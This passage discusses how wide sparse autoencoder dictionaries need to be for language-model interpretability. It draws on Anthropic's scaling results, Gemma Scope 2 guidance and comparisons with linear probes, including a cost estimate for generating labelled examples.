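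The choice of tasks also matters, because benchmarks of this kind test attributes such as language and profession, which are common enough to get latents in a narrow dictionary. By Anthropic's rule, widening from 32,768 to 524,288 latents should mainly add concepts that occur less than once in 33,000 tokens, so an average score over common attributes would hardly change. Widening could also lower a score if it splits one useful latent into several.

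The second set of numbers shows that ordinary tests can miss large changes. The ratio divides by the error on ordinary tokens, so better reconstruction of those tokens could explain part of the increase, but their error cannot have fallen nearly enough to explain a 690-fold range. Low precision is another possible cause, because every SAE in the grid used an 8-bit optimiser state, but with full precision the ratio still rose from 2.8 to 17 between 32,768 and 131,072 latents. All the SAEs were trained without the large-activation tokens, so the grid shows that wider dictionaries extrapolated worse, not that they would fail on large activations included in training.

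### Is the extra width worth paying for?

Templeton and colleagues argue for much larger dictionaries because they think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Their strongest evidence is the link between concept frequency and the number of live latents, together with the London boroughs that Claude could name but the dictionary lacked. They call brute-force scaling untenable and suggest routing to reduce the compute per latent, and using gradient information to learn rare features from less data.

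A theoretical argument also allows for more latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, cites theory and memorisation experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its model dimension. If Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12,000 dimensions, as GPT-3 does, the square is 144 million, which is about four times the width of Anthropic's largest dictionary but well short of a billion. The argument gives only a growth rate, though, so the actual number could be much higher or lower.

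For practical work, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends moderate widths. It says that dictionaries with 262,000 latents and 30 to 60 active per token should suit most people looking for latents tied to a behaviour. For circuit analysis, it says that wider transcoders give richer results but suggests that users may prefer 16,000 latents because the computation can become very heavy. This advice is based on experience, not a benchmark. Anthropic's examples offer some support, since the latents for errors in code and for functions that perform addition, two of the most abstract in its paper, came from its narrowest dictionary.

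Others would spend the money on simpler methods. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe on the raw activations scored 0.926 on the tasks in Goodfire's grid, far above any of the SAEs. That comparison favours the probe because it could use all 2,304 dimensions, while the SAE classifiers could use at most five latents. But in Spanioli and David's tests, even a classifier that used every latent in a layer scored about two percentage points below a probe.

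Probes need labelled examples for every concept, whereas a dictionary supplies millions of directions at once. Templeton and colleagues argue that a single training run can therefore serve many uses, and that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. They also built probes for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended.

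Labelled examples have become cheap, which weakens the cost argument for dictionaries. Generating 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each for one concept with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $2 at the batch price. Training and labelling a million-latent dictionary costs roughly $3,200, which would pay for examples of 1,600 concepts. Probes are therefore better value for a short list of known concepts, if the generated examples resemble real text. They can't replace a dictionary when the aim is to discover concepts that aren't known in advance.

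A direct test of width would require training dictionaries of several widths, with token budgets proportional to width, and comparing each with probes trained on the same examples, with the test concepts grouped by frequency. If wide dictionaries did better only on concepts rarer than one in a million tokens, most users could stop at 262,000 latents, but those searching for rare dangers would have a reason to use more.
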